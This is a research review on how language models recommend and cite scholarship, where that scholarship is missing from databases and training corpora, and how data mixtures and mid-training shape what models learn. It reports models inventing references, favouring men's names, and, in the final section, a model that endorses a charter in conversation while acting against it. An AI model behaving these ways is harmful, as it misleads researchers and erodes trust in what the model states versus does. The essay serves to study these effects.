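Language models tend to recommend famous work when asked what to read. In most experiments, the references that models gave from memory were cited far more often than those scholars chose for the same papers. It is much less clear whether models also neglect scholarship from particular countries or languages, because few experiments test this and most check the models' references against databases that miss much of that scholarship.

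### Two ways to answer a request for reading

When a model answers from memory, it generates titles and authors as it does any other text, without checking that the works exist, so some of the references are garbled or invented. A gap in a database can affect such an answer only indirectly, through what the model learned in training.

Models can also search for literature. *Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2026) describes the usual design of research assistants built on language models. A bibliographic database supplies candidate references, the model filters or ranks them, and the user sees the final selection. A gap in the database directly affects that selection, because the model can't select a work that the database didn't supply.

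The description doesn't say which products use which database, but the choice affects what they can find. An assistant that relied on OpenAlex could miss most of China's core philosophy and religion journals. A chatbot that searches the open web could find some of their articles, if the search engine ranked them high enough.

Even a work in the database can be ranked low if its abstract is missing, because models often rank candidates by title and abstract. OpenAlex lacks abstracts for many African articles.

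### What models recommend from memory

In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (2025), Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues gave GPT-4 the opening sections of 166 machine-learning papers with anonymized citations and asked it to suggest a reference for each citation. About 64% of its suggestions existed. The median citation count of the real ones was 1,326 higher than that of the papers' original references. This preference for highly cited work remained after the researchers controlled for year, venue, title length and number of authors, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 gave similar results.

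*How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment covering all fields. The researchers gave GPT-4o the abstracts and basic details of 10,000 papers and asked for as many references as each paper contained. Of nearly 275,000 suggestions, 43% matched a real work. About 90% of these were among the most-cited 10% of papers in their field and year, and over 60% were in the top 1%, more than twice the share among the papers' own references.

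Part of this could arise because models recall famous titles best, which would make the references they get right mostly famous. The researchers therefore compared the real suggestions with an equal number of each paper's most-cited references. The gap persisted in most fields but was not statistically significant in philosophy, history, geography, geology or medicine. Philosophy had only 15 papers, too few to rule out a sizeable difference.

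*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) tested ten models in four areas of science and engineering. The models' confirmed references had median citation counts ranging from 359 to 1,133, compared with 50 to 100 for typical papers in those areas. Between 77% and 92% of these references were open access, compared with roughly half of the literature. Naser suggests that the models draw on the text most available in training. That would give free Latin American journals an advantage over paywalled ones, but their low citation counts, and often their language, would work against them.

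Models also seem to avoid disagreement. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, took 1,746 language-processing papers, removed sentences containing citations, and had six models, including GPT-5.1, write replacements. Between 11% and 17% of the models' sentences contrasted or disagreed with the cited work, compared with 19% of the originals. When the original sentence was critical in this way, the models kept that stance only 35–51% of the time. The models favoured highly cited work most strongly, by a factor of up to 4.5, when citing it in support. This preference was much weaker when they cited critically, and two models then chose less-cited work than the original authors had.

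If models behave the same way in political theory, a model asked for reading on *sumak kawsay* would readily recommend Eduardo Gudynas's much-cited article with approval, and would less often mention the scholars who dispute the idea's ancient origin. But this extrapolates from computer science, where papers often cite rivals just to report a better score.

The same experiment found one possible benefit of using models. Authors cited themselves or a direct collaborator 7–10% of the time, while the models suggested such work less than 2% of the time. Robeyns suspects that philosophers tend to cite people they have met. A model has no such acquaintances, so its suggestions could lead a philosopher in Oxford to work from Nairobi, but they might equally replace a colleague's obscure paper with one by a famous stranger.

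All four studies looked up references in bibliographic databases and either treated those they could not match as nonexistent or left them out of the citation comparisons. A correct reference to an unlisted monograph could therefore earn no credit, as in the test by Smith and colleagues. In the 10,000-paper study, a manual check of 58 rejected references found that five were real. In Naser's study, another model with web search judged eight of 75 rejected references to be real. These samples came from all fields or from the sciences, and the error is probably larger in philosophy, where books make up more of the literature. The tests may therefore exaggerate how closely models keep to well-indexed work.

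### Do models favour scholars from rich countries?

Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Recommended?*, found no evidence that models repeat the gap when they recommend literature. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the Chinese model GLM-4 to name 50 important papers and 50 important scholars in each of four fields of AI. They compared the answers with lists they had compiled from citation rankings and screened by hand. The models' lists did not differ significantly from these in gender, race or country. All three models named a larger share of scholars from developing countries than the comparison lists contained, but this difference was not significant either.

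*The Unique Taste of LLMs for Papers* (Tian, Liu and Bu, 2024) reported the same pattern, but it is an earlier version of the same work, not a second confirmation. "Developing" covers all countries below the top band of the United Nations' human development index, including China, a leader in AI research. We can therefore learn little from the result about scholars in Senegal or Ecuador.

The comparison list matters even more. Suppose a model names 50 scholars, eight of them from developing countries. If the 50 most-cited scholars include five from those countries, the model over-represents them compared with that list. If 20 in every 50 people publishing in the field work there, the same answer heavily under-represents them compared with researchers in the field. Tian and colleagues used a list of most-cited scholars, so they tested whether models add to the inequality already present in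 citations, not whether models reproduce it.

The results on citation counts show how much this choice matters.

| Study | Field | Comparison | Citation counts of the models' references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algaba and colleagues | Machine learning | References the authors chose | Much higher |
| Liu and colleagues | Language processing | References the authors chose | Up to 4.5 times as high, but sometimes lower for critical citations |
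| Naser | Four areas of science and engineering | Typical papers in the area | Several times as high |
| Tian and colleagues | Four fields of AI | Highly cited papers, screened by hand | Lower on average |

The first and last studies both include GPT-4o. Its output seems skewed toward famous papers when compared with an ordinary bibliography, but less so when compared with a list of the most famous papers.

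A list taken from a database has a different weakness, which is that it omits whatever the database omits. *Whose Name Comes Up?* (Barolo, Valentin and colleagues, 2025) compared the physicists that six open-weight models recommended with records from the American Physical Society and OpenAlex. That is reasonable for physics, which OpenAlex probably covers well. But a model could match OpenAlex perfectly on Chinese philosophy and still leave out most of the field.

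Human citation practice would be a poor standard in philosophy too, because articles in elite English-language journals cite so little work in other languages. A model that matched their citation patterns exactly would show no bias in an experiment like Algaba's, even though it would also cite little of that work.

### Does searching solve the problem?

Search should reduce invented references, but it doesn't ensure that a model finds the relevant work. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) describes a test of "deep research" agents, which search repeatedly and then write a report. The agents had to find the papers behind an expert-made collection of data on calcium binding. Claude Opus 4.8 did best and found about half. GPT-5.5 found 39%, and Edison QA3, an agent built for literature searches, found 30%.

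Opus 4.8 found 74% of the papers in its best run and 37% in its worst. At least 37% of the papers were therefore found in the best run but missed in the worst, and gaps in a database can't explain those omissions. If an agent finds little African work on personhood, a second search may find more, so one poor result doesn't show that the work is missing from the index.

Search may not make a model more critical of the work it cites, either. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 live web search, its citations remained about as uncritical as before.

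Once a search has produced candidates, the model's own preferences can affect which ones it selects. *Who Gets Cited?* isolated this step by giving four models the abstracts of 660 articles, each with a list of 20 to 48 references that the article had actually cited. Invented male or female English names replaced those of the references' authors, and the models had to pick the ten most relevant references from each list.

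GPT-4o favoured men when one gender outnumbered the other. The model appears to have selected a reference roughly 9% more often under men's names (6% in the humanities), based on a comparison in which men and women took turns as the minority. The two Claude models tended to favour whichever gender was in the majority. With equal numbers of men and women, no model showed a significant preference. Telling the models to ignore gender helped only a little.

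The experiment did not vary country or language. But if models also favour the majority country or language, a list that is mostly English because of the database would become slightly more English after they rank it. Hiding the authors' names would remove one cue, though a title or abstract can also reveal where a work comes from.

### Tests in philosophy and political theory

These experiments provide little evidence about ethics or political thought. The 10,000-paper study included only 15 philosophy papers, and the study by He had 120 humanities articles but no separate result for philosophy. Tian and colleagues tried "ethical AI" as a topic, then dropped it because most of the suggested titles were fake. Smith and colleagues included political science, but only in English.

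*Whose Name Comes Up? III*, a later study in the series on scholar recommendations, describes existing audits as centred on English and limited to single disciplines. It tests 43 models across six scientific disciplines, using prompts that vary in language and location, and checks the recommended scholars against Semantic Scholar.

Philosophy Now's *News February March 2026* (2026) reports on a more informal inquiry by *The Times* into ChatGPT's favourite philosophers, in which Hannah Arendt came first. Even if that answer is stable, it doesn't show which works ChatGPT would recommend.

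Researchers could usefully test this in Confucian ethics by asking models for reading in both Chinese and English, with and without search. They should compare the answers with lists from people who teach the subject in China, Korea and elsewhere, and check unfamiliar titles in library catalogues as well as citation databases. If a model omitted a standard Chinese work from memory but found it by searching, its memory would be the problem. If it recommended the work from memory but a database-backed assistant could not find it, the database would be a more likely cause.

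### Could recommendations widen the gap over time?

Both papers by Algaba and colleagues warn that models could reinforce existing citation patterns. In a full feedback loop, models would recommend visible work, authors would cite it, and later databases and training corpora would contain more text about it, so the next models would recommend it even more. The evidence is much better for some of these steps than for others.

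| Step | Observed | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Models recommend work that is already prominent | Yes, mainly in the sciences | That the preference is as strong in philosophy |
| Authors cite what models recommend | Some papers contain references that models appear to have invented | That this has made authors' citations more concentrated |
| Databases give the cited work more prominence | Citation databases count citations, and Scopus and Web of Science consider them when selecting journals | That citations suggested by models have changed which journals get in |
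| Later models learn the cited work better | Models recall facts better when more documents contain them | That citations suggested by models have added enough text to matter |

The second step matters most. Naser cites audits that found fabricated references in peer-reviewed conference submissions after several reviewers had missed them. Some authors evidently copy references without checking them, presumably including real ones. But an author who cites a famous article at a model's suggestion might have cited it anyway.

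Even if models do shift citations, the shift may not keep growing. Suppose people writing on a small topic give 40% of their citations to one famous article, while a model gives it 70%. If a quarter of all references come from the model, the article's share rises to 47.5% (three-quarters of 40 plus a quarter of 70). It then stays there unless the extra citations lead people or the next model to favour the article more, which would create a feedback loop. None of these experiments followed successive models and the literature they were trained on.

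Some factors would make models less likely to repeat the gap. Models suggest fewer papers by an author and the author's collaborators than the author would cite, and better search could bring up work that the author didn't know and the model wouldn't have suggested without it. Scholars also relied on rankings and citation counts long before chatbots, so models should be compared with the search tools they replace. If those tools already put the most-cited articles first, switching to a model might change very little.

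## How could the missing scholarship be collected?

Much of the missing scholarship is already online and free to read. Getting it into a training corpus mostly requires better catalogue records, clear permission, and developers who keep text in languages other than English. Older books and journals also need scanning. Slovenian researchers have scanned part of their national library's holdings, which supplied about a quarter of the Slovene text in the main stage of training a Slovene language model.

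### What is there to collect?

*Geographical and Disciplinary Coverage of Open Access Journals* (Maisonobe, 2024) compared three databases with ROAD, an international directory of open-access publications. ROAD listed 62,701 active titles, of which OpenAlex included 34,217, Scopus 7,351 and Web of Science 6,157. A developer who relied on OpenAlex would have missed about 28,500 titles, though the number has probably fallen since OpenAlex rebuilt its catalogue. Relative to each database's size, Africa was as under-represented in OpenAlex as in Web of Science.

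Regional indexes could fill part of this gap. SciELO's Brazilian collection had 317 active journals and 503,000 documents in February 2024 (SciELO, 2024). About 61% were available in Portuguese, 49% in English and 3% in Spanish. The shares add up to more than 100% because SciELO publishes some articles in two languages. An English-only filter would lose the 51% with no English version, or about 257,000 documents. SciELO stores its articles as structured text, so a developer wouldn't need to extract them from PDFs. The bilingual articles would also teach a model how scholars translate Portuguese concepts into English.

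Redalyc, based at the Autonomous University of the State of Mexico, began in 2003 with journals from Latin America, the Caribbean, Spain and Portugal. Redalyc and AmeliCA's *An open infrastructure for advancing science as a global public good* (2024) explains that since 2018 Redalyc has accepted journals from anywhere, as long as they don't charge authors. Scopus and Web of Science lack most journals of this kind.

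African Journals Online hosts 967 journals from 40 countries, according to its home page. It has 286,327 full-text articles, and 170,971 of them are open access. While 365 of the journals are from Nigeria, only 92 are from Algeria, Egypt, Libya, Morocco, Sudan and Tunisia combined. The collection could supply a lot of African philosophy in English, but very little in African languages. Across 670 African open-access journals, only 26 articles from 2010 to 2020 were in an African language. A developer who wanted ethical arguments in Yoruba would have to look for books, theses or recordings, or pay people to write new material.

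China's main platforms already hold the full texts of Chinese journals, so the obstacle is getting permission to use them. Ruiter (2026), in *Towards Citation Justice*, recommends the Chinese platform CNKI, SciELO and AJOL to readers who want more non-Western literature, but names no Arabic database. A university's subscription to a commercial platform may not allow training language models on its content. Paterson (2026), in *Text or data mining and use of AI*, tells users of a British university library that most of its suppliers forbid using their content as input to generative AI.

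Books are harder to find than articles, but the Directory of Open Access Books is a good place to start. It listed over 76,000 books in December 2023, more than 30,000 of them in languages other than English, according to Dony, Kuchma and Ševkušić's *Dealing with Multilingualism and Non-English Content in Open Repositories*. University repositories, which hold theses as well as articles, contain work in hundreds of languages, according to COAR's *Multilingual and Non-English Content*.

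Developers would need to combine sources like these and search them with specific terms as well as general ones. Ruiter looked for research on dementia among indigenous peoples in Web of Science and OpenAlex and found 1,439 different studies, only 165 of which were in both. In Web of Science, adding terms such as "Maori" and "Inuit" to "indigenous" raised the number of results from 298 to 592. Someone collecting Andean political thought would have to search for *sumak kawsay*, *suma qamaña* and *buen vivir* as well as "indigenous philosophy".

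### Repairing the records

The Confederation of Open Access Repositories (COAR) is an international association of the archives where universities post research. Its *Good Practice Advice for Managing Multilingual and non-English Language Content in Repositories* (2023) covers several of the problems that make scholarship hard to find.

**Language labels.** COAR asks repositories to record the language of the document and, separately, of each title and abstract. A database would then be less likely to mistake a Chinese article with an English abstract for an English one, as OpenAlex often did.

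The repository of the Serbian Academy of Sciences and Arts, for example, holds work in more than 15 languages. Anyone who deposits a document must choose its language from a list. They declare every language in which the full text appears, but not a second language used only for the title, abstract and keywords.

Repository software can make the missing scholarship harder to collect. EPrints, a widely used program, doesn't record the language of items by default. The protocol that lets other databases copy repository records doesn't pass on the language of the metadata, and COAR has asked software developers to fix this.

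Better language labels would mainly help developers who want to find Portuguese text. They would add nothing to an English-only corpus and could shrink it slightly, because Portuguese articles with English abstracts would no longer be labeled as English.

**Names and scripts.** COAR recommends keeping titles in their original script, spelling authors' names as they appear in the document, and including each author's permanent identifier. Dony and colleagues explain that cataloguers got used to romanising names because older systems couldn't handle other scripts. Different romanisation rules then produced different spellings of the same name. An identifier can connect all of an Egyptian philosopher's articles even if three databases spell the name differently.

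Registering DOIs would make more African articles visible to services such as Unpaywall, but it would do less for Chinese journals, whose existing DOI records are hard to get in bulk. In *A small step towards the epistemic decentralization of science*, Alonso-Álvarez (2025) instead copied descriptions from AJOL's web pages and matched them with OpenAlex records to cover Africa. This is quicker than waiting for hundreds of journals to register DOIs, but AJOL's descriptions are limited and any errors in them may carry over.

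A DOI is little use to a developer if the link to the article fails. Foppiano and colleagues tried to download PDFs for 37.5 million Unpaywall entries that listed an address for one, and got 31.7 million. The other 5.8 million, about 15%, failed because, for example, the address was incomplete or led to a web page instead of the file. Repairing these links might recover more text than some scanning projects, although the researchers don't report how many of the missing documents were in languages other than English.

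Foppiano and colleagues found that 32.4% of the open-access documents they collected were clearly reusable. Among the documents with a licence they could identify, the share was about 70%. If the remaining documents were reusable at the same rate, stating every licence clearly would raise the overall share to about 70%. The gain would probably be smaller, because some journals that state no licence may not want to allow reuse.

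### How Slovenian researchers used their national library

Slovene is a good test of what a small language community can do. In *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language*, Vreš, Arčon and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 40 billion tokens of Slovene text are available, compared with the 30 trillion used to train Meta's Llama 4. That is too little to train a competitive model from scratch, so they continued pretraining Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on about 140 billion tokens. These included text in Slovene and the related languages Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian, as well as English text to keep the model from losing what it had already learned.

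The main stage used 101 billion tokens, about 49 billion of them from Slovene sources. The final stage used another 20 billion, chosen for quality. The table shows the main sources of Slovene text across these two stages.

| Source | Tokens | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| National and University Library | 12.8 billion | Mostly old newspapers, journals and books, with some modern scientific work |
| University repositories, to 2018 | 2.7 billion | Mostly theses |
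| University repositories, 2019–2024 | 2.3 billion | Theses and other academic work from three universities |
| PDFs from the web | 7.9 billion | Mixed |
| Web pages | 18.1 billion | Mixed |

Two journals of mathematics and physics supplied fewer than 100 million words, so the team added machine translations of English mathematics to that part of the corpus. Medical books, papers and blogs supplied 1.6 billion tokens. The list has no separate collection for philosophy or political thought, but the theses and library books in the corpus presumably include some on those subjects.

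The library had already produced text versions of some of its scans with an older character-recognition program. Vreš and colleagues found so many errors in them, especially in the books, that they started again from the page images. No single program worked well on everything:

- Marker was the fastest but had trouble with complicated layouts.
- Llama 4 read academic work most accurately, but it was the slowest and needed a machine with at least 640 gigabytes of graphics memory.
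- Nanonets, a much smaller model, coped best with old newspapers but sometimes inserted false text or got stuck repeating itself.

The team ran Marker on the library works whose titles they knew, checked a few examples from each publication, and used one of the other programs where the results were poor. For works with no title information, they used Nanonets from the start.

Llama 4 and Nanonets handle one page at a time, so another model joined the pages. It removed blank pages, advertisements, headers and footers, and rejoined words split across two pages. Simple filters then corrected wrongly encoded forms of the letters č, š and ž. In text from Nanonets, the filters also deleted paragraphs longer than 15,000 characters and kept only one copy of any paragraph that appeared more than 100 times in a document.

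The library sent no catalogue records with the scans. Developers need this metadata even when they have the full text, because without subjects or dates they can't easily select the works on ethics, repeat the best ones in training or leave out a colonial-era travel book. Theses helped to make up for the age of the library's copyright-free works. They suit the purpose well because students often summarise a debate at length in their own language.

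The finished model beat the original Gemma model on six of ten Slovene test scores and practically tied on a seventh. But the scores can't show what the library contributed, because the tests were mostly translations of English ones and didn't cover Slovene thought, and because the team added all the sources together.

### Less common scripts

Slovene is easy for character recognition programs because it uses the Latin alphabet with three extra letters. Dony and colleagues note that these programs support some languages poorly and that a few scripts are still not in Unicode, the standard that gives each character a code. A program can't properly record a letter that has no code, even if it recognizes the letter's shape.

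Small differences in character accuracy lead to large differences in how many words are correct. If a program reads 99% of characters correctly and its errors are independent, it gets about 95% of five-letter words right. At 95% accuracy, it gets only 77% right, and a model would be learning from text with nearly one word in four misspelled.

Scans also take far more computing than modern PDFs, which already contain digital text. Foppiano and colleagues estimate that GROBID can process about 120 PDF pages a second on an ordinary server, while Nougat, a model that reads page images, takes 3.25 seconds a page on a graphics processor. At those speeds, 100,000 books of 300 pages each would take GROBID about three days and Nougat, on one processor, about three years. GROBID can't read a scan with no digital text, so old books would need a program like Nougat. A national computing centre could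 spread the work over hundreds of processors, but a university library in a poor country might not be able to pay for it.

### Are other regions doing the same?

Several groups are building national or regional models, though not necessarily from library collections. The chipmaker NVIDIA supported the Slovene project through an initiative that also covers the Middle East and other parts of Europe and Asia. Vreš and colleagues name two other model families in that initiative, the Polish Bielik and the multilingual Falcon, but don't mention library scanning for either.

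Recent work from Latin America may need less scanning because SciELO and Redalyc already host so many articles. Regional organisations have also run early trials of search across languages, according to COAR's *Breaking language barriers in science through semantic multilingual search* (2025). Such search could let a reader find a Portuguese article by searching in Spanish, but it wouldn't add the article to a training corpus.

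Some of the largest new projects in India and Africa concern everyday language. ABC News' *Gates Foundation launches coalition for more representative language data sets for AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the foundation announced a coalition of 60 partners, including Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation. The coalition aims to reach more than three billion people over five years by coordinating work on languages that AI tools serve badly. An Anthropic executive acknowledged that the company's products "lag in many African languages in particular".

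The coalition's reported aims concern uses such as health care, education and farming, and do not include scholarship. Google, one of the partners, is funding the collection of over 150,000 hours of speech from every district of India. Recordings like these could help a chatbot understand a farmer or a pregnant woman, and they may contain moral views that no journal has published. They are unlikely to contain a philosopher's theory of personhood and the objections to it. The partners were still working out how to run the coalition, so they could decide to add journals, theses or library books.

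### Who should give permission?

Some authors and communities may not want developers to collect their work at all. MBLWHOI Library's *When AI Learns From Our Knowledge* (2025) objects that developers often gather open-access work without its authors' knowledge or consent. A scholar who put an article online for students to read may not have meant to help a company build a product.

Developers have probably used much of this work already. Authors Alliance's *Institutional Repositories and AI Scraping* (2025) argues that material in university repositories is very likely being used for training, since permission need not be explicit and few repositories have strong barriers. This weakens the practical case for refusing, but it doesn't answer the moral objection. The argument also applies least to the works at issue here, which crawlers have missed.

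Collecting text can also burden the people who host it. Authors Alliance quotes a report that AI companies' bots generate up to 97% of the traffic at some open-source software projects. A university department with one small server might respond by blocking every crawler, which would remove its journal from search engines as well as training data. Offering the journal's full text as a single download would reduce the load and let the journal state its terms.

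According to AJOL's description of its service, journals must guarantee the permissions it needs to offer downloads. Those permissions don't clearly cover training language models, so a careful developer would ask the journals too. The developer could feasibly write to AJOL's 452 open-access journals, but not trace everyone who wrote the more than 170,000 articles. Journals with paid staff are more likely to reply, however, so a corpus limited to journals that agreed would still favour richer institutions.

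A fee paid to a small journal could cover its DOIs, scanning and staff. But the journals that most need the money often charge nobody, and some of their supporters distrust commercial involvement. AmeliCA, a Latin American initiative for non-commercial publishing, points to companies' purchases of scholarly services such as Mendeley and SSRN, and warns that publishing funded by author fees will draw resources away from public infrastructure. The *Manifiesto sobre la Ciencia como Bien Público Global* (2023), from the Global Summit on Diamond Open Access, calls for science to be a global public good. One could argue from that principle either that anyone may train models on the work or that companies shouldn't profit from what the public paid for.

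**Community control.** The Mozilla Data Collective, a platform described in the ABC News report, lets communities upload language and cultural data on their own terms. This suits oral traditions better than asking an author for permission. An anthropologist may own the copyright in an article about a Kichwa ceremony, but the people who described the ceremony may reasonably expect a say in how the article is used. It can be hard to decide who speaks for them, particularly when they disagree about their own tradition, as people do about *sumak kawsay*.

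Authors who chose an open licence such as CC BY have already allowed commercial reuse, so collectors would need to write to far fewer people for permission. But many authors chose their licence before chatbots existed, and CC BY requires credit, which models trained on millions of texts rarely give.

### How a strict licence rule favours some regions

Accepting only clearly licensed work, as Common Corpus does, can bring back the regional skew that its makers hoped to reduce. Suppose two regions each publish 1,000 free articles on ethics. In the first, large publishers attach a CC BY licence to 800 of them. In the second, university departments run the journals and attach CC BY to 200 articles, forbid commercial use of 300, and give no readable licence for the other 500.

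A developer who accepts only CC BY would take 800 articles from the first region and 200 from the second, so the second region's share would fall from half to a fifth. If the departments added the missing licences to the other 500 articles, and half turned out to be CC BY, the second region would contribute 450 articles, or 36%. Better records would fix that part of the gap. The rest would reflect editors' choice not to let companies use their work, which a developer could change only by persuading or paying them.

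Even people who want more multilingual scholarship to be found and reused may choose a licence that forbids commercial use. COAR published its guidelines under one, so Common Corpus's rule would exclude them.

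## Would adding the missing scholarship change what models learn?

Adding the missing scholarship would probably help models explain positions that many scholars in a tradition discuss. It would help less with arguments found in only one or two articles. It might change a chatbot's advice very little unless developers also changed post-training. The evidence is indirect because it comes from experiments with invented biographies, animal welfare and Norwegian newspapers, not with ethical or political scholarship.

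### How far would a billion tokens go?

A billion tokens of missing work on ethics and political thought would be about 100,000 papers at the average length of Olmo 3's academic PDFs. With about seven copies of each, the Olmo team's limit, they would supply 7 billion tokens, or 0.12% of the team's 5.93-trillion-token training mixture. That is nearly three times the share of Wikipedia and Wikibooks.

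The extra computing would be cheap. According to Ettinger and colleagues, the main pretraining run for their 32-billion-parameter model took 9.5 days on 512 graphics processors and 35 days on 1,024. At their price of $2 per processor-hour, the run cost about $1.95 million for 5.5 trillion tokens, so training on another 7 billion would cost about $2,500.

How much a model would learn from a 0.12% share depends on how often each idea recurs. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained small models on web text mixed with biographies of invented people. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost none of the facts when 1.28 million biographies made up 30% of its training text, but about 80% of them when the biographies made up 40%. Repetition hardly helped below the threshold share. When biographies made up 20% of its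 training text, a smaller model saw each one about 3,000 times and still recalled almost nothing.

Gu and colleagues explain this by limited capacity. A model lowers its overall prediction error most by storing what recurs often, so a fact that is rare relative to everything else isn't worth the space. The frequency a fact needs falls as models grow:

threshold frequency ∝ 1 / M^(α + 1)

M is the model's size, and α measures how quickly larger models get better at predicting web text. The theory predicted an exponent of 1.28, and the experiments gave 1.15. A model ten times larger can therefore learn facts that are 14 to 19 times rarer.

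Extending this rule to a 32-billion-parameter model suggests that a fact would have to appear roughly 50 to 120 times in Olmo 3's mixture for the model to learn it. If seven copies of the new collection were the only source, between 7 and 18 separate passages in the collection would have to state the fact. This estimate is rough at best, because it extrapolates from a much smaller model and from birthplaces to philosophy. Gu and colleagues also expect less abrupt thresholds in varied real-world text. Still, the claim that *sumak kawsay* offers an alternative to conventional development would easily pass the threshold, while an objection found in one article would appear only seven times.

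The collection would make up a larger share of mid-training data. Olmo 3's mid-training used 100 billion tokens, so a single copy would be 1% of the total.

### Repeating, selecting and rewriting

Repeating training text works better for some subjects than for others. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that four passes over the same mathematics text worked nearly as well as training on four times as much new mathematics text. With Wikipedia text, two passes did little harm, but heavier repetition was much worse than new text. Scholarship on ethics is probably more like Wikipedia, since each article makes claims that the others don't.

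*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reports more encouraging results from much heavier repetition. Models pretrained on a mixture containing 5% specialist text, from a small dataset repeated about 33 times, did better after further training on that dataset than models pretrained only on general text. But a billion-token dataset would have to be repeated about 300 times to make up 5% of Olmo 3's mixture.

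A model can learn more of a collection when it is trained on only part of it. In one experiment by Gu and colleagues, making biographies 30% of the training data lowered the model's scores on general tasks by about two percentage points, and the model still learned almost none of them. When the researchers kept a random half of the biographies, the model recalled 37% of the facts with an acceptable loss of general ability. With a collection on *sumak kawsay*, though, whoever chose which half to keep would also be deciding whether the model learned the eco-Marxist position.

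Rewriting avoids that choice by stating each fact more briefly and more often. The same researchers added one-line summaries of each person's name, birth date and occupation to Wikipedia biographies. Summaries equal to 10% of the original text quadrupled the number of facts learned, and raising that to 30% multiplied it by 20.

Arguments are harder to summarize. A summary such as "*buen vivir* requires an anti-capitalist society" would teach models a disputed claim as fact. An accurate summary would also have to include who holds the view, who rejects it and why, and the gain from summarizing would probably be smaller at that length.

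### Keeping and translating other languages

Developers can keep documents in other languages without making a model noticeably worse in English. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) trained models with 3 billion parameters on 40 billion English tokens and 60 billion in other languages. The English score was 50.1% with 25 other languages and 49.6% with 400, a difference well within the margin of error. When the researchers gave small languages extra weight, English scores were about seven points lower, although the models predicted English text nearly as well as before.

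If the developer adds the other languages without removing English, the main cost is a longer training run. If Olmo 3's language filter removed about 55 million PDFs of the same average length as the English ones, keeping them would have added about 530 billion tokens and $190,000 to the main run. Carefully selecting such text may even improve a model's performance in English. *UberWeb* (2026) reports that better filtering of non-English data raised English scores by an average of 1.2%.

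Keeping Spanish-language texts would not by itself fill the gap in Latin American thought. Karmim, Pino and colleagues (2026) found in *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* that models know Spain's culture better than Latin America's. A developer who wanted Ecuadorian political thought would have to look for it specifically.

A developer committed to an English-only corpus could machine-translate the articles into English instead. Translation could help because models often fail to use in one language what they learned in another, but the evidence is mostly indirect. *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that removing bilingual documents, less than 2% of the corpus, made models much worse at translation but barely affected other tasks across languages. SciELO's bilingual articles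 might therefore teach a model to translate a Portuguese concept without helping it use the argument in English. Having the argument in English probably matters more for that than having the two versions side by side.

Translation can also distort a tradition. If a program translated *buen vivir* as "the good life" thousands of times, models trained on those translations would learn the wrong concept. Lee and colleagues adapted their moral dilemmas to each culture because direct translation leaves American details, such as Thanksgiving, in Korean or Hindi stories. A translator of scholarship can't change details in this way without misreporting the author. Keeping key terms in the original language, with an explanation, would be safer.

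### Changing what developers select

Developers could add commentaries on the *Analects* or essays on Ubuntu to the examples of good web pages used to train Olmo 3's scoring program. The score helps determine how often developers repeat a page in the training data, so the change could matter a lot for essays on websites. It would do little for journal PDFs, because the team divided those by topic but not by this score in pretraining.

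Filtering training data can have large effects. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) reports that a Portuguese model trained only on the tenth of a corpus that was educational and scientific beat a model trained on all of it. But the tests were general Portuguese benchmarks, and a filter that improves scores on them could still discard most political theory.

Developers could also add questions about ethical traditions to the tasks that determine the data mixture. Performance on other tasks would drop slightly. When the Olmo team optimised its mix of web topics, tasks improved by an average of 0.056 bits per byte, and none got worse by more than 0.035.

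The small size of the team's trial models is a harder problem. By Gu and colleagues' rule, a fact would have to appear roughly 3,000 to 8,000 times as often for a model with 30 million parameters to learn it as for a model with 32 billion. The trial models would answer questions about Confucian ethics almost at random whatever the training mixture, so the trials would give no reason to include more writing on the subject.

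Ettinger and colleagues use a better test when choosing mid-training data. They continue training one copy of an existing model on 5 billion tokens from a candidate source and 5 billion of web text, and another copy on 10 billion tokens of web text alone, then compare the two. At the pretraining rate, each run would cost about $3,600, even for the 32-billion-parameter model.

### Can mid-training change a model's values?

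Texts written to promote a value can change a model's answers, at least for a while. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, had a language model write about 2,500 documents, mostly in the style of institutional reports. The documents described organisations that took animal welfare into account and got better results, and included the claim that helpful AI systems naturally develop empathy for other creatures. They didn't tell readers to care about animals.

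A Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning about animals after training on these documents. A copy trained on compassionate answers to questions scored 40%, though it had learned from far fewer tokens. The researchers found no significant loss on a test of general ability. But after further training on 5,000 ordinary examples unrelated to animals, both models scored about 52%.

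*Helpfulness Hurts* (Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) tested whether the kind of post-training matters. The researchers took a similar model, mid-trained on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals, and trained copies of it further on either programming or general helpfulness. The table gives the models' scores on 30 English questions about animals.

| Training after the compassion texts | Score |
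|---|---|
| None | 60.2% |
| Example answers about programming | 65.2% |
| Example answers to general requests | 35.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on programming | 30.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on general requests | 15.4% |

When models were trained on example answers, the effect lasted through training on programming but not through training on general helpfulness, possibly because answering everyday requests teaches a model what to mention and what to leave out, and animals seldom come up. Reinforcement learning on programming halved the score, so training on programming can also weaken the effect.

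The study used one small model and no third kind of post-training, so it can't show whether programming protects values or general helpfulness damages them. The general example answers were of uneven quality, and the copy trained on them did badly even on control questions, which suggests broader damage. On a separate test of moral reasoning, the programming copy led by 25 points in one English run but by only about 3 in another that used the same number of English questions.

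In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) used models with up to 110 billion parameters. They trained one on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for assigning ships fairly, then gave it 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%, but the model still recited and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before.

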